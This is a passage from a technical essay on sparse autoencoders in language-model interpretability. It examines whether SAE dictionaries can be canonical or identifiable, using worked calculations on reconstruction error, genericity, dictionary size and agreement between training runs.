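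The pragmatic view is limited, however, because a dictionary's usefulness does not establish claims about the model, such as the claim that it gave an answer *because* a certain feature was active. Zhang and Wang say that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for causal claims.

### Sparse data are themselves exceptional

The existence view relies on theorems that hold for almost every *sparse* data set, but almost no data set is exactly sparse. This follows from an original count of unknowns.

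Consider the case where activations have 768 dimensions and the dictionary has 4,096 columns, with 40 features active per data point. With column lengths fixed, the dictionary has 4,096 × 767 unknowns, about 3.1 million. Each data point supplies 768 equations and adds 40 unknowns for its code, which leaves 728 conditions on the dictionary. With more than about 4,300 data points, there are more conditions than unknowns, and the data sets that some dictionary of this size can represent exactly with 40 active features per point have measure zero among all data sets.

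So a genericity argument cannot show that a network has true features of this kind. That is a separate hypothesis about the network, which needs support from data. So far the data support it only approximately, since none of the SAEs of these sizes that Nelson and colleagues trained came close to describing Pythia's activations exactly.

### Is a trained network a generic point?

Even if the hypothesis is true, the network's dictionary must not be one of the exceptions. It is reasonable to think it isn't, because training starts from random weights. If no training step maps a set of weights with positive measure onto a set of measure zero, the final weights still have a probability density, so they avoid any fixed set of measure zero with probability one.

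But training can bring weights very close to such a set without reaching it. Weight decay, a common training method, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks a weight by 0.1 percent per step and nothing counteracts it, the weight falls to about 0.005 percent of its initial size after 10,000 steps. The weight is never exactly zero, so it still counts as generic, but the difference from zero may be too small to matter.

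Training may also push features towards special arrangements. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its theorems on the observation that, in small networks, features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. Such arrangements violate the spark condition whenever k is 2 or more. The earlier union bound does not rule them out, because it assumes independent noise in all 768 dimensions.

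Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs generally fail to recover true features unless those features are extremely sparse. One of their examples suggests that this result, which appears to support the existence view, may instead reflect ambiguous codes. Three features have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Those strengths produce the same activation, so no method could tell from the activation which set is the true one. The SAE has the right columns, but the codes are ambiguous because the columns are in a special position. With extreme sparsity, opposite features are almost never active together and the ambiguity disappears, but a code with 40 active features is far from that limit.

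A genericity assumption also cannot guarantee the varied supports that Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires, because which features occur together is a discrete fact about the text and the network.

### Reconstruction error and the theoretical margin

On the stability view, a trained SAE's error must be small enough for a stability theorem to apply. Nelson and colleagues' standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 columns and 40 active features, has a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length one. This must be the squared length of the whole error vector, because if it were an average over the 768 coordinates, even a reconstruction of zero would have an error of only 0.0013. The square root of 0.166 is 0.41, so the typical error is 41 percent of the activation's length.

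Garfinkle and Hillar require ε < L₂(A)/C₁, where ε is the largest distance between the two dictionaries' reconstructions of any data point. The most favourable value this limit could take, in an original calculation, follows from three facts about columns and data points of length one:

- L₂(A) is at most 0.71, the value for columns at right angles.
- L_k(Y_S), which appears in the denominator of C₁, is at most 1/√40, or 0.16.
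- C₁ also contains the factor r + 1. The theorem needs 4,096r/40 supports, which is a whole number only if r is a multiple of 5, so r + 1 is at least 6.

The limit is therefore at most 0.71 × 0.16/6, or about 0.019. If two SAEs each reconstruct every activation to within η, their reconstructions differ by at most 2η, so η would have to be below about 0.009. The typical error on Pythia is about 44 times that. The theorem's actual limit at this size is far smaller still, below 10⁻⁹⁹, because of its counting step.

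The reconstructions of two SAEs could be closer to each other than to the data if both SAEs miss the same parts of the data. The theorem's limit applies to the distance between the two reconstructions, which researchers could measure directly. With errors of 0.41, though, the reconstructions would have to be nearly identical to meet that limit.

The theorem's pessimistic constants are not the only cause of the trouble, because an error of this size can hide features even in the easiest case, where two features are at right angles and only one is active at a time. For data of length one, an error of 0.41 means that a data point can lie 24 degrees from its feature's direction. If one point lies 24 degrees from the first feature, towards the second, and another lies 24 degrees from the second, towards the first, the points are only 42 degrees apart. A single column halfway between them then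 fits both with an error of 0.36, which is lower than the error of 0.41 from the two true columns.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, go further and say that the strong overlap between SAE features makes a canonical dictionary impossible to find. This is too strong in general, because exact data can determine two columns only 10 degrees apart. Overlap only shrinks the margin, as in the earlier example of two columns at an angle θ.

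These examples concern the worst possible errors. Random errors in many dimensions would mostly cancel over a large data set, and Garfinkle and Hillar expect that their conditions could be relaxed considerably for such noise. So a large error does not prove that the features are unrecoverable. But an SAE's error is not random noise. Leask and colleagues' "make sure" feature shows that an SAE can make larger errors on a particular kind of input because it lacks the feature for that input, and more data would not average these errors away.

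### Does the answer change with dictionary size?

Suppose a data point activates two columns at right angles, each with strength 1, and training penalizes the sum of the strengths, which is 2. A single column along the diagonal could produce the same activation with strength √2, or about 1.41, so adding that column lowers the penalty if the dictionary has room for it. Dorrell uses this argument to show that, for a wide enough dictionary, giving every data point its own column is an optimal solution. Data points on the same ray from a common centre can share a column, and points close to the centre need none. So when broad features split into narrower ones as an SAE grows, the SAE is not necessarily approaching the network's real units.

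A defender of the existence view can reply that the true size is the smallest one at which the data have an exact sparse description, such as six columns in the example of colours and shapes. Leask and colleagues' SAEs show no sign of such a size on GPT-2. With between 35 and 44 active features on average, the squared error falls from 2.72 for 768 columns to 1.46 for 12,288 and 1.21 for 49,152. The last doubling, to 98,304 columns, still reduces it by 6 percent. A true size might still lie beyond that range.

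Dictionary size also matters on the pragmatic view. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with fewer columns than the layer has concepts must either miss some concepts or merge several into one feature. A dictionary with too many columns must have unused features or duplicates. This assumes a definite number of concepts, which depends on the level of detail chosen for the explanation. For language models, nobody has a full list of the concepts at any level. One size can therefore be better than another for a stated use, but the preferred size will change with the use.

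### Can a subspace be canonical when its directions are not?

Data can determine a plane without determining any direction in it, as in the earlier example of two features that always occur together and have Gaussian strengths. This can also happen with a single cyclic quantity. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues on a group of GPT-2 features whose combined output for weekday names forms a cycle.

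If activations spread evenly around a circle, rotating the dictionary within the plane of the circle gives another dictionary that fits equally well, so no improvement in training would make the columns reproducible. The plane is still unique, and it could count as atomic if the position on the circle does not split into two quantities that vary separately. The natural unit would then be the plane, and the definition of canonical features could apply to a list of subspaces.

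This works only if the subspaces are small. On average, a random direction in 768 dimensions has 0.3 percent of its squared length in a given plane, so finding a feature that lies almost entirely in one would be informative. The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be shared between runs has an effective dimension of about 450, and a random direction has on average 59 percent of its squared length in a subspace of that size. To make the shared subspace part of a canonical description, researchers would have to divide it into small blocks that also reappear from run to run.

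### Agreement between runs and agreement with the network

Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. An SAE is statistically identifiable if independent training runs on the same distribution of data give nearly the same dictionary and codes. It is structurally identifiable if it recovers the true concepts behind the data, which here would be the network's own variables. Researchers can estimate statistical identifiability by training several times, but they cannot check structural identifiability directly in a language model because they do not know the true variables.

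A claim to have discovered the canonical list requires agreement between runs. If two columns are each within 22.5 degrees of the same true direction, they are within 45 degrees of each other. So when a feature's best match in another run is more than 45 degrees away, either one run has missed the feature or at least one version is more than 22.5 degrees off. In both cases, at least one of the dictionaries is not the canonical list, and we can't tell which from the runs alone. A feature that appears in only one run could still be real, if each run finds a different part of a longer list, but the evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than the SAE.

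Agreement between runs is not enough to call features canonical, because a training penalty can make runs agree on one dictionary among many that fit. Dorrell shows that the usual training objective for SAEs can make them agree on the wrong columns. Suppose a network has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles, for "labrador", and adds both whenever the text mentions a labrador. An SAE with these two columns incurs a penalty of 2 for each mention. If the second column instead points along the sum of the two directions, the penalty falls to 1.41, and the "dog" column no longer responds to labradors. The true pair of columns is therefore not an optimum, and every run could agree on the altered pair instead. Dorrell proves that the true pair is not an optimum at any angle between the two directions, unless they coincide.

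The same thing seems to happen in practice. Dorrell derived a condition that any two features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and such nested pairs violate it. He tested it on about 14 million pairs of features, from 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2, and found no violations on the kind of text used for training. So the absence of nested features from an SAE is no evidence that the network lacks them. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code. A dictionary that is optimal for one kind of text may therefore not be optimal for another, even for the same network.

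Observing more of the same activations cannot settle which variables the network uses. Later layers receive only the activation, not a code, so two codes that give the same activation have the same effect on everything the network does afterwards. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the activation along one feature's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected for that feature.

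Miller and colleagues made such changes in a network they had adapted to its dictionary. They trained an SAE with 65,536 columns and a penalty on overlap between columns, fixed the columns, and inserted the SAE into Gemma 2 2B after layer 13, so all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model with the SAE in place. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" in an arithmetic problem with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624.

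Miller and colleagues built the dictionary into this network, so it is part of the computation. This provides a language model in which the right answer is known, although it does not show that an ordinary network contains such a dictionary. Training new SAEs on the activations that leave the inserted layer, and counting how many of the built-in columns they recover, would directly test whether SAEs find the network's own variables.
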